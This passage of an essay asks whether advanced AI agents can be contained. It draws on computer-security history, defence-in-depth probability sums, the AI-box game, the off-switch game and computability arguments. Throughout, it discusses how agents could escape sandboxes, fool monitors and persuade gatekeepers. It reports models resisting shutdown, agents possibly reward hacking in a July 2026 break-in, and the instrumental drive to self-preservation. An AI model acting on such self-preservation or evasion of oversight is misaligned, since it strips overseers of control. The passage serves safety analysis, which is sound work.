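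The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean a true horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

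It is much less clear that the result carries over to other kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's tests of judgment, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Kapoor and colleagues had agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up as papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do when success is easy to verify and what it can do otherwise.

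*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the companies' own data on how they use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would amount to a delay of about a year and a half at METR's doubling rate. Naam reports that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

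Operators have a good explanation for such gaps. Dave Beckett, a production engineer at Crusoe, points out in *A World Model for Operations* (2026) that a computer can compile and test a piece of code a million times, so developers can train a model on the results. Running a live service doesn't provide feedback that is so easy to collect. Whether a change was right depends on several things at once and may change over time, and operators usually find out through an incident. Beckett considers simulation as a solution. However, a simulation contains only what its makers know, and Oxide's engineers did not know that the network card needed a second reset.

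The second premise therefore still holds as a claim about time. Physical trials are slow, and AI still does much worse where success is hard to define than it does on code. Cantrill's stronger claim, that AI "cannot engineer autonomously", already looks doubtful for software. He has never dismissed AI as a tool, and his company has published guidance on using language models. In April 2026, Willison quoted him as complaining that the models lack the virtue of laziness, since work takes them no effort and they will keep adding to a system until it is bloated. This complaint is about their taste, and it assumes that they can produce a great deal of working code.

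### Whether people could refuse

In the talk, Cantrill credits his daughter with the observation that AI "has no arms or legs". He returned to the point in September 2026, in *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026), to answer Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, shares that estimate. Cantrill replies that robots cannot do the physical part of engineering today and don't seem likely to within that decade. He says digital systems have only as much power over the physical world as people permit.

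Cantrill is right about the robots, but an AI could hire people. One of his own stories shows how readily engineers pay others to do physical work. A batch of circuit boards failed because someone had loaded the wrong reel of parts into an assembly machine. Oxide found the mistake by inspecting a board, and its manufacturer helped it rework about 1,200 boards in about 96 hours. A manufacturer deals with its customers largely through drawings, emails and payments, all of which an AI agent can produce. Even in Cegłowski's caricature of Bostrom, the AI persuades people to give it access to factories or to make custom DNA. Suppliers can check who is ordering and why, so Cantrill's call to enforce the existing rules is a stronger answer to this than his point that an AI has no arms or legs.

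People also have to know there is something to refuse. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's employees did not know about the July break-in for several days. Cantrill imagines humanity uniting happily against a hostile program, and perhaps it would if the hostility were obvious. But people would side with an agent that was making money for its owner and had done nothing obviously wrong. Under the third premise, people therefore have real leverage over AI, but only while they are paying attention and broadly agree on what to do.

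### Hard to build does not mean easy to contain

Cantrill's argument is about what an AI could do in the world, and has little bearing on whether people could contain one. If he is right, an escape would matter less but be just as likely. The programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick treats the two questions separately. His *Big AI to humanity* (2026) discusses a newspaper essay in which rogue AIs "hack out of their container" and design a supervirus. He complains that such predictions are rooted in science fiction, but says that AIs hacking out of their containers is plausible and already happening.

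Kapoor and colleagues don't rely on containment either. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want societies to prepare for that. Cegłowski said, "We can't even build a secure webcam," and pointed out that even heavily audited code that has been in use for years can contain crippling errors. He meant this as a reason to doubt that anyone could build a superintelligence with safe values, but it is equally a reason to doubt that anyone could contain one.

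The same goes for Cantrill's bugs. The processor maker's own test missed the fault in the regulator, and Oxide's engineers didn't notice that the network card needed a second reset until they wrote their own startup software. Engineers who build sandboxes depend on similar components and documentation. Oxide had to find one particular fault each time before it could continue, while an agent trying to escape a sandbox could use any fault that worked.

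## The case from computer security

Security specialists have spent decades defending systems against opponents who need to find only one flaw, and they have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from this experience. Some think that an industry that still can't secure ordinary websites has little hope of containing a machine more capable than the people trying to contain it. Others point out that engineers have nearly eliminated some of the most common kinds of flaw, and that they design browsers to run untrusted code on the assumption that some defences will fail.

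### A filter that kept failing

*Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022) presents one of the bleakest versions of the argument. Its author is a penetration tester, someone organizations pay to break into their systems and report how, and draws lessons for AI from more than 20 years of attacking and defending software.

One client hired elspood every year, and each time elspood reported the same flaw, cross-site scripting. Websites often display text that visitors type, such as names or comments. If a site handles that text carelessly, other visitors' browsers may run it as a program that can act inside their accounts. The client wrote a filter to recognize the attack in elspood's report. The next year elspood rewrote the attack and the filter missed it, so the client made the filter more complicated. The real fix was to encode whatever visitors typed so that browsers would only display it.

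A list of known attacks only helps against those attacks, and an intelligent opponent will look for one that isn't on it. elspood still recommends making the list, because the software industry had to see many examples of cross-site scripting before people understood what a correct fix looked like. The worry is that AI researchers won't get that many examples, since the first serious failure might kill everyone. Developers have seen many real failures since 2022, including the break-in of July 2026, and have survived them all. This weakens the worry about faults that show up in today's systems, but not about faults that appear only in much more capable ones.

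elspood also found that the best predictor of how many security defects an organization's software contained was how strongly its leaders rewarded security. One employer threatened to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it. Few organizations have much reason to be so strict. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. Much of the cost of a breach falls on customers, and elspood expects the cost of careless AI research to fall on everyone.

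One of elspood's lessons concerns bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. By elspood's estimate, probably only a few programs of any complexity could go a year under a million-dollar bounty without a payout. This is one person's estimate, but recent experience with the Firefox browser fits it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about) reports that a single release in April 2026 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an Anthropic model, even though Firefox's developers had been looking for such flaws for years.

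From this, elspood concludes that people should expect "total annihilation" by default from an unaligned AI that optimizes powerfully enough. The bounty argument doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only that almost any barrier has a hole somewhere. Banks run on software that would fail elspood's test, and they survive because they notice thefts, reverse payments and call the police. A hole in a sandbox would be as bad as elspood fears only if the AI looked for it, got through before anyone noticed, and could then do irreversible damage.

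### Removing a whole class of flaw

Google had the same trouble with cross-site scripting as elspood's client, and mostly got rid of it. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), by Google's security engineers, reports that a large web application such as Gmail used to have tens of these flaws a year. Training the developers was not enough, because a big application can have hundreds of places where one slip creates a hole. So the engineers changed the tools. The functions that send text to a browser now accept only a special type of data, and only approved code can create that type, after making the text safe. If a developer forgets to use it, automatic checks reject the program. The total for all applications built this way has fallen to the low single digits, and nobody has reported such a flaw in the web version of Google Photos.

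Kern (2025) explains in *Safe Coding* that more testing would not have achieved this, because tests sample only some of the ways a program can run, whereas safety is a claim about every possible run, including those an attacker provokes. Google's approach puts each risky operation inside a small module that experts can check thoroughly, and relies on the programming language's checks for the rest.

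Google now writes much of Android's new code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these errors fell below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent. The Android team had found one such flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and caught it before release. Code in the older languages had averaged about 1,000 per million lines. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. But even if they found another hundred, the rate would be about a fiftieth of the old one.

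Security follows incentives, as elspood says, and they helped here too because the safer method was also quicker. Changes written in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in review, and developers had to withdraw the larger ones only about a quarter as often.

But elspood's own record is better than the gloomy conclusion suggests. After a decade of failing to "solve" security, elspood looked for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible, and found them for roughly 80 percent of web vulnerabilities. That is a huge improvement for a company defending itself against ordinary criminals, but less comforting against an opponent that can search the other 20 percent thoroughly. Alex Gough, who works on Chrome's defences, makes a similar point in *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*. Gough expects engineers to fix all the memory errors one day, leaving only mistakes in a program's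 logic. Two such mistakes had let a real attacker out of Chrome's sandbox.

Browsers are probably the closest everyday parallel to boxing an AI, because they constantly run programs written by people their users have no reason to trust. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that an attacker has already taken over the part of Chrome that displays a web page. The engineers then try to stop the attacker from reading another site's passwords or turning on the microphone without the user's consent. The document lists the known gaps, some of which exist because phones lack the resources to isolate every site. Google may pay people who find new gaps.

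Mozilla concedes in one short text that "no layer is bulletproof" and that attackers have long had the advantage. For years the realistic aim was to make attacks on Firefox too expensive for almost everyone, but Mozilla now believes that "the defects are finite" and that AI will let defenders find them all. Defenders can search their own code before they release it, so easier searching should favour them. Bruce Schneier agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided that fixes reach users quickly.

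This optimism has two problems. First, Anthropic found that the same improvements made its model better at both fixing flaws and exploiting them. Second, the number of defects is finite only for a given version of a program. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new bugs might appear faster than anyone finds the old ones.

Still, a company defending an AI sandbox has one large advantage over the defender of a browser, because it decides what goes into the test environment, where to put the alarms, and when to wipe everything and start again. The environment can contain almost nothing, whereas a browser has to work with the whole web.

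### What three barriers add up to

Security engineers rarely rely on one barrier. They use defence in depth, several barriers arranged so that the failure of one does not decide the outcome. Suppose an agent would have to get past a sandbox, a filter on network traffic and a monitor that halts suspicious activity, and each stops 95 percent of attempts. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is

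0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that a single flaw defeats all three, perhaps because they run on the same operating system. The chance of escape becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 in 100.

The shared flaw makes the risk about 80 times higher. Strengthening the barriers would hardly help, because even if each stopped 99 percent of attempts, the flaw would keep the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers would do better to run the monitor on separate hardware.

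Even with no shared flaw, the risk adds up over many attempts. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.000125)^10,000 ≈ 0.71, or 71 percent.

A burglar could not try to break into a house 10,000 times, but a thousand copies of an agent would need only ten attempts each. Copies that all tried the same thing would gain little from their numbers, but a capable agent would vary its approach and learn from its failures, in which case the calculation overstates the defender's chances. The calculation also assumes that every attempt starts at the first barrier. An agent that could keep its position after passing a barrier would need an average of 20 attempts at each one, or about 60 in all.

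Defenders can also improve these odds. A fourth independent barrier of the same strength would cut the 71 percent to about 6 percent. If an alarm led someone to stop the agent after ten attempts, the chance of an escape through three barriers would be only about 1 in 800. The confident view therefore depends heavily on independent barriers and few attempts, and a capable attacker undermines both by looking for shared flaws and finding ways to make many attempts with little effort. In Anthropic's figures for hijacking one of its models, the success rate rose from about 0.1 percent on a single attempt to 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts.

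Barriers built into the AI itself also raise the question of whether they would fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety methods that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the methods would add nothing. Dung and Mai then compare seven real safety methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. The three methods that take the fewest resources to use, all of which train a model on feedback, share five weaknesses, including that a model might pretend to have the right goals during training.

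Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that work outside the model, which they consider promising because such safeguards differ so much from the techniques it covers. A sandbox combined with good training should therefore protect people better than two kinds of training with the same weaknesses. Anthropic similarly treats secure infrastructure as one of several necessary layers, and wants its models to behave well when the other layers fail.

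### When the possible attacker is the workload itself

Most sandboxes hold a program that does not need to interact with anything outside, but an AI agent is usually useful because of what it can access. For example, an outsider trying to steal from a company's payroll would have to steal a password, get into the network and avoid attention. An agent that runs the payroll is the workload, the program that the system exists to run, so it already has a valid password and permission to send money. It could pay the wrong person without setting off any of the defenses that the outsider would have to get past.

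Chrome's engineers have run into a version of this problem. They distrust the part of the browser that displays pages but trust its developer tools, which programmers use to inspect a page. The tools need access to everything on the page, so the engineers reason that treating them as hostile would protect nothing in practice. An agent with access to all of a company's systems would be in much the same position, because even a perfect boundary around the agent would have most of what the company cares about inside it.

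Security specialists have long dealt with insider threats, people who misuse access they legitimately hold. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organization's goals. Such an employee seems loyal, passes audits and does valuable work, and the problem shows only in a situation the audits did not cover. The survey concludes that no test before release can detect such an agent, but this follows from its definition of the threat as an agent that behaves correctly whenever it is being evaluated. The conclusion does not establish how often training produces such agents or whether real ones would be so consistent.

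Many precautions against dishonest employees also work on AI agents, such as giving each person only the access the job requires and insisting on a second signature for large payments. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) lists misbehaviour by the model itself as a risk alongside careless users and outside attackers. Where possible, its engineers keep passwords and keys outside the sandbox so that an agent cannot leak them, whatever its reasons. They distinguish such hard limits from training and automated monitoring, which make bad behaviour less likely but will always miss some of it.

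A company can also test and monitor an agent in ways no employer could with a person, such as putting it through the same situation a thousand times or recording every command it gives. But a second signature is less reliable when both signers are copies of one model than when they are two employees, who have different histories and usually different motives. The copies have the same training, so they may have the shared flaw described in the calculation, and whatever led the first to make a bad payment may lead the second to approve it.

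Anthropic's experience so far partly supports both sides. The widely used isolation software held up, while a part the company had built itself failed. That is a good sign for mature barriers, but agents are new and much of the software around them is custom-built. The engineers also found that isolating an agent on a customer's computer hid its activity from the customer's security tools. Strengthening one layer had weakened another, an effect that a calculation would miss if it assumed the barriers were independent.

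Some alignment researchers now design safeguards on the assumption that the model may be untrustworthy.

### Whether training is an adversary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, wants alignment researchers to adopt the security mindset. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) argues that this mindset misleads researchers about how AI systems acquire their values. Pope argues that machine learning behaves unlike any older field. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a neural network does little harm, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption scheme usually ruins it. Pope adds that nobody would recommend the security mindset for raising children, who are the best example we have of minds acquiring values.

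Pope's main objection is that training involves no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But a training method that gave AI systems good values 99 percent of the time would be very close to a solution, because the training process does not adapt to defeat it.

A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve the model's score. It has no goals that depend on whether the people using it succeed, but the model it produces might. Pope accepts that a sufficiently misaligned AI would be an adversary, and doubts that any method could withstand unlimited hostile intelligence. He therefore thinks the aim should be to avoid creating a hostile system. Yudkowsky wants that too but thinks it is much harder, so they disagree less about the security mindset than about how often training goes wrong.

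Defenders of the security mindset reply that this is why developers need it before training starts, when they choose what to reward. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it can produce a model that exploits a loophole even if no one is plotting against the developers. If the model becomes an adversary, the developers have already made the choice that led to it.

Pope's 99 percent figure also applies to a single use of the method. If each new model had an independent 1 percent chance of bad values, the chance that at least one had them would pass 50 percent at the 69th model. A model with bad values might still do no harm, since the barriers around it would remain, but those barriers would have to work against an insider.

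Developers test a model, find something wrong and train it further, often many times. If each round corrects only the behaviour that the test caught, they are doing what elspood's client did with its filter, and a model that behaved badly only outside the tests would pass. If the model instead learns a general lesson from each correction, the training is more like encoding everything that visitors type. Pope expects the model to learn the general lesson, arguing that a learner rewarded for doing something will tend to do similar things later.

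## The theoretical case that a capable optimizer is hard to contain

Alignment researchers had a theory of why an AI might resist control long before anyone had trained a model that could try. In this theory, a system with a goal and enough ability to pursue it can become an opponent, even if it has no bad values or wish to live. Such a system will find gaps that its designers missed, which may include the people guarding it. Containment strict enough to remove the danger would leave the system with very little useful work to do.

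### Staying on as a means to other ends

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) considers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so nearly anything that keeps it running serves its goal. It would also have reason to copy itself onto other machines and take other people's resources. Omohundro, a computer scientist, compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, but that people in some audiences stood up red-faced and screaming.

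The general form of the argument is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) lists five sub-goals that would serve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The second is a particular problem for developers who hope to correct a system later. An agent whose goals are changed will stop working towards its current ones, so by its current goals the correction is a loss. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so designers can't count on an intelligent machine being kind. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom urges humility about what goals a superintelligence would have, but not about how it would pursue them.

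Popular retellings often omit the qualifications in Bostrom's version. The thesis applies only to agents with goals that extend into the future. An agent that can copy itself might let someone switch off one copy if others would carry on, which makes a complete list of copies even more important for an operator. The thesis also doesn't predict which actions an agent will take. Bostrom quotes Omohundro's definition of these "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so training might counteract them.

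It is less clear that trained models have the lasting, consistent goals the argument assumes. Omohundro thought self-improvement would produce them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy travelling in circles. He expected a system that could rewrite itself to remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploited them. Bostrom was more doubtful, because an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it never meets anyone who would exploit the inconsistency. A programmer might write a goal into a chess robot, but developers train a language model on examples and feedback, and its apparent goal can change with the wording of a request.

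But a short-lived goal may be enough to make an agent hard to contain. An agent halfway through a day-long task has a reason to keep running until it finishes, and agents can finish increasingly long tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test, and they may have been reward hacking, which doesn't require a long-term goal.

Shutdown tests don't fully support either side. *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (Clarke, 2025) quotes a news summary of controlled experiments in which several advanced models "sometimes" resisted shutdown commands, even when explicitly told to allow them. An engineer who thinks of a model as a passive tool would not expect any resistance, while an ideal chess robot would resist whenever resistance helped. The behaviour alone doesn't show why the models resisted. A model may have learned to value its own survival, or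 it may have given more weight to the instruction to finish a task than to the instruction to stop. The second fault sounds easier to train away, but until someone does so, the operator faces the same resistance either way.

### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

A system with a reason to escape also needs a way to do it. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro predicted that a capable system would treat barriers as problems to solve. If its designers forbade it to change its own code, it could build a second program to do the forbidden calculations, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one and change the new layer instead. Neither would break the rule as written. He thought trying to block every such route was hopeless.

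Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical program that takes one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, only one input in 10^2,300 is bad, so a program receiving a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program may be able to construct a bad input in an afternoon. Years of faultless operation are therefore good evidence that random accidents won't break the program, but poor evidence that it can withstand an intelligent search for bad inputs.

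In the dialogue, the danger comes from the search and does not depend on malice. Anything that selects strongly for unusual outcomes will push a system into states its designers never considered. A capable optimizer working on an innocent task could do this too.

Most programmers can imagine an attack and block it, which Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia. The security mindset also requires them to doubt their own assumptions. For example, an ordinary paranoid protects a file of passwords by hiding it, then encrypting it, then hiding the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker might trick it into doing so. Someone with the security mindset has the computer store only a "hash" of each password, which is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. An attacker who steals the file still doesn't have the passwords. When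 a user logs in, the computer repeats the calculation on the password they enter and compares the result with the stored hash.

Hiding seven keys in seven places would not be much better than hiding two, because an attacker who has found two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. The three barriers shared this flaw, which made them much weaker than they looked. Using the hash is better than adding keys because it removes an assumption, while more keys only make the system more complicated.

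Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. He had proposed measuring how fast a system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight. When someone replied that such rapid progress was unlikely, he answered that nobody should have to guess. The system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, and it should wait for permission before using a new ability. A stop button assumes that an operator is watching and can react in time, an assumption that failed badly in the July 2026 break-in. Most security engineers would agree with Yudkowsky's advice, since they already prefer to list what a program may do rather than what it may not.

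They are less likely to accept the dialogue's further claim, that nobody should run an AI whose search would hurt people if it succeeded. By that standard, a model that looks for a way out of its sandbox is already a failure, however good the sandbox is. Browser engineers can't adopt this rule, because browsers have to run programs that may be hostile. AI developers have more choice about what they build, so the rule is a sensible aim for them, but they still need a sandbox in case they fail to meet it.

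The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), argues that novelty is the deciding factor. Ordinary paranoia and off-the-shelf software may be enough for a simple, familiar system, but not for one so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices. An AI sandbox is partly familiar and partly new, and Anthropic's trouble with a component it built itself fits this distinction well.

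### The people who guard the box

Even if an AI is isolated, or "boxed," a person has to read its output, and there is usually someone who can release it. When people told Yudkowsky that they would refuse to let the AI out, he offered to play the AI and try to change their minds.

Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, over a private text chat, for at least two hours each time. The other player, the gatekeeper, would receive $10 in the first game, or $20 in the second, for keeping the AI in. Yudkowsky could not offer anything real in return for his release, and the gatekeeper had to decide to let him out, not be tricked into it. Both gatekeepers let him out. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret so that sceptics could not read the winning argument and conclude that it would never have worked on them.

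Yudkowsky later played three more games, for stakes in the thousands of dollars. *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports that he won the first, lost the next two and then gave up because he disliked what losing did to him. His overall record of three wins in five games is consistent with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 percent. That range doesn't account for how the players came forward. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

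The secrecy is a bigger problem than the sample. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether his argument would work on a trained operator or only on people already interested in the dangers of AI. A gatekeeper in a game can also give in knowing that nothing will get out. On the other hand, a human played the AI and had only a couple of hours, whereas a real system might talk to thousands of employees for months.

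Other people have also played the game, and both sides have won. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the losing AI player complains that it was like dealing with a bureaucracy, because the gatekeeper kept saying that a test was illegal or going off to check with a colleague. A sensible organization might behave this way, but Yudkowsky's rules limit how much it helps the gatekeeper. If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed, and the gatekeeper may not consult real friends.

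The frustrated player still gained access to, among other things, the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and live video from people's phones. Under the rules, the AI was still in its box, but a security engineer would not have called it contained.

*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, written in a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, cites a well-known case from outside Yudkowsky's game. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was "a sweet kid". He made confidential information public, invited a lawyer to represent the chatbot and lost his job. LaMDA almost certainly had no plan to persuade him. If enough people talk to a system, one of them may be persuaded by accident, which is a good reason not to let any one person release it. The article recommends delaying important decisions and having groups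 make them, defences that the lone gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game lacks.

### Isolation against usefulness

Developers could avoid most of these risks by letting almost no information out of the box. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* treats every channel between the model and its researchers as both a source of knowledge and a route for manipulation, and proposes weighing the benefit of each bit against its risk. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a test score given as a whole percentage carries fewer than seven. A page of free text can carry thousands, which leaves plenty of room for persuasion.

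Once a model is capable enough, removing a researcher or a tool for inspecting the model may make a project safer, because each gives the model another way to influence people. Most engineers would want more monitoring of a dangerous system, and they would usually be right, since containment can fail unnoticed without it. The two views are easier to reconcile if the monitoring is automatic and its reports are short.

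A narrow channel can still be valuable to a drug company, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one compound out of a list of a million. The same article suggests that a box limited to multiple-choice answers, each carefully checked by many experts, might hold even the most intelligent AI. So some people who take the danger very seriously still think containment could work. But twenty yes-or-no answers could not carry the code for a new program, let alone operate a customer's accounts. The agents that companies now sell need wide channels in both directions, and this weakens the case for relying on isolation far more than any doubt about whether a box would hold.

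### An off switch that a machine would leave alone

A different approach is to give the machine a reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

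Suppose the robot thinks that its plan has a 0.8 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.2 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the human knows which case it is and always chooses correctly, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one doesn't. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot does better by leaving its switch alone, because a human who presses it is telling the robot that the plan was bad.

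Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whichever kind of plan it is. Waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e.

Waiting beats acting at once only if the overseer's error rate, e, is below one third. If the overseer is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 2, and the robot would serve the human better by ignoring them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

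The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's skill. If the robot is certain that the plan is good, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), where e is the chance that the human is wrong, so waiting is worse whenever e is above zero. At 99 percent confidence, waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. A robot whose goal is to help people may therefore override them because it is too confident.

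A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the paper's model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so someone who wrongly stopped the good plan 12 percent of the time would let the much worse one through only about 2 percent of the time, which makes waiting more attractive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and describes the specific patterns in the original paper as typically unrealistic.

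Other assumptions do more of the work:

- The robot's aim is the human's benefit, which the chess robot's is not. Giving a machine that aim is most of the alignment problem.
- The human can tell whether the plan is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) takes up the case where the players see only part of the situation. An overseer who lacks the relevant facts will make mistakes however rational they are, and to the robot this can look much like a high e.
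- The off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If it had another, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.
- There is only one decision. An agent that runs for a day makes thousands, and may learn from earlier ones that its overseer is careless.

Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot extremely unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, more uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The developers of a language model can't directly set its uncertainty to, say, 20 percent, so the right amount would have to come from training.

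The off-switch game assumes that the robot can disable its own switch. An operator might object that the robot's preferences wouldn't matter if the switch were in another building. Separating them is a good precaution, but it only helps if the robot can't affect what happens in that building and somebody knows when to use the switch. The game is most useful as a second line of defence, describing how a machine would have to reason for people to stay in charge if the physical separation failed.

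### What computability theory rules out

The boldest claim against containment is that it is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases this claim on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

No harm checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. If one could, it could be applied to a new program that runs any program T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. Assuming T itself is harmless, the new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker's result would reveal whether T finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so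 a perfect harm checker for the machine would have to work for every program.

The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) is sound, but it has little to do with intelligence, since it applies just as well to checking text editors. The preprint acknowledges that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for all practical purposes, that their phones won't start a nuclear war. It expresses doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but says that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

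*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a safety research centre at Cambridge, gives the reply that most software engineers would give. It points out that engineers need to check particular programs, not every possible one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Developers can also write programs in a form that is easier to verify, and researchers have proved that an entire operating system does what its specification requires.

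An imperfect checker can also be useful if it errs on the side of caution. Google's tools for preventing cross-site scripting reject any program they can't confirm is safe, including some harmless ones. Turing's proof allows this, because it only rules out a checker that is right every time. Even according to the 2021 paper, approximate methods could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. Sandboxing doesn't require prediction at all, since nobody has to work out whether a program would misuse a network connection if the computer it runs on doesn't have one.

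CSER also suggests that developers could build an advanced AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That was reasonable in 2021, but customers now buy coding agents to write and run new programs. Engineers therefore have more hope of verifying the isolation software than the agent, because the isolation software is one program, far smaller than the collection of everything an agent might write. Even so, a proof won't cover one of Lampson's covert channels, such as small changes in the computer's speed, if the specification leaves it out. CSER also concedes that a program's effects can be very hard to predict in practice, even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

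### Whether the more capable side always wins

Some writers don't discuss specific barriers. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that "the more capable entity wins". It cites the Spanish victory over the Aztecs and humans' dominance over chimpanzees, whose numbers fell by 80 percent in about a century even though killing them is illegal. On this view, people who demand to know exactly how a superhuman AI would defeat humanity put too much faith in governments and armies.

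However, the Aztecs did not have the Spanish in a box, nor did chimpanzees have humans in one. The essay's AI doesn't break out of a box either. It starts as a trusted adviser inside an AI company, and rival countries then let it automate their factories and armies because anyone who refuses falls behind. People give up control in this story, so it bears on the organizational claim. A commenter replies that the last step can't happen if people keep control of dangerous equipment, such as drones and laboratories that could make viruses, and Cantrill would probably agree. The essay responds that a sufficiently clever AI would deceive the people in control, which is plausible but assumes an ability that the comparison with chimpanzees does not establish.

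In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky is more careful on this point than many people who share his conclusions. He writes that if a system has no flaws at all, it doesn't matter how much cleverer the attacker is, because security "is not an arm-wrestling contest". Intelligence only helps an attacker find flaws that already exist. Practitioners can take some comfort from this if they can build a flawless system. So far they have done so only for small, carefully specified pieces of software, and an agent needs to use much more than that.

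Ability in one field does not guarantee ability in another. Agents are weak at open-ended work, and that weakness may well extend to long-term plotting. But a model could become very good at escaping a sandbox while still being poor at deciding what to do next, because breaking through a software barrier has a clear test of success.

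## Whether a trained model can be fixed like other software

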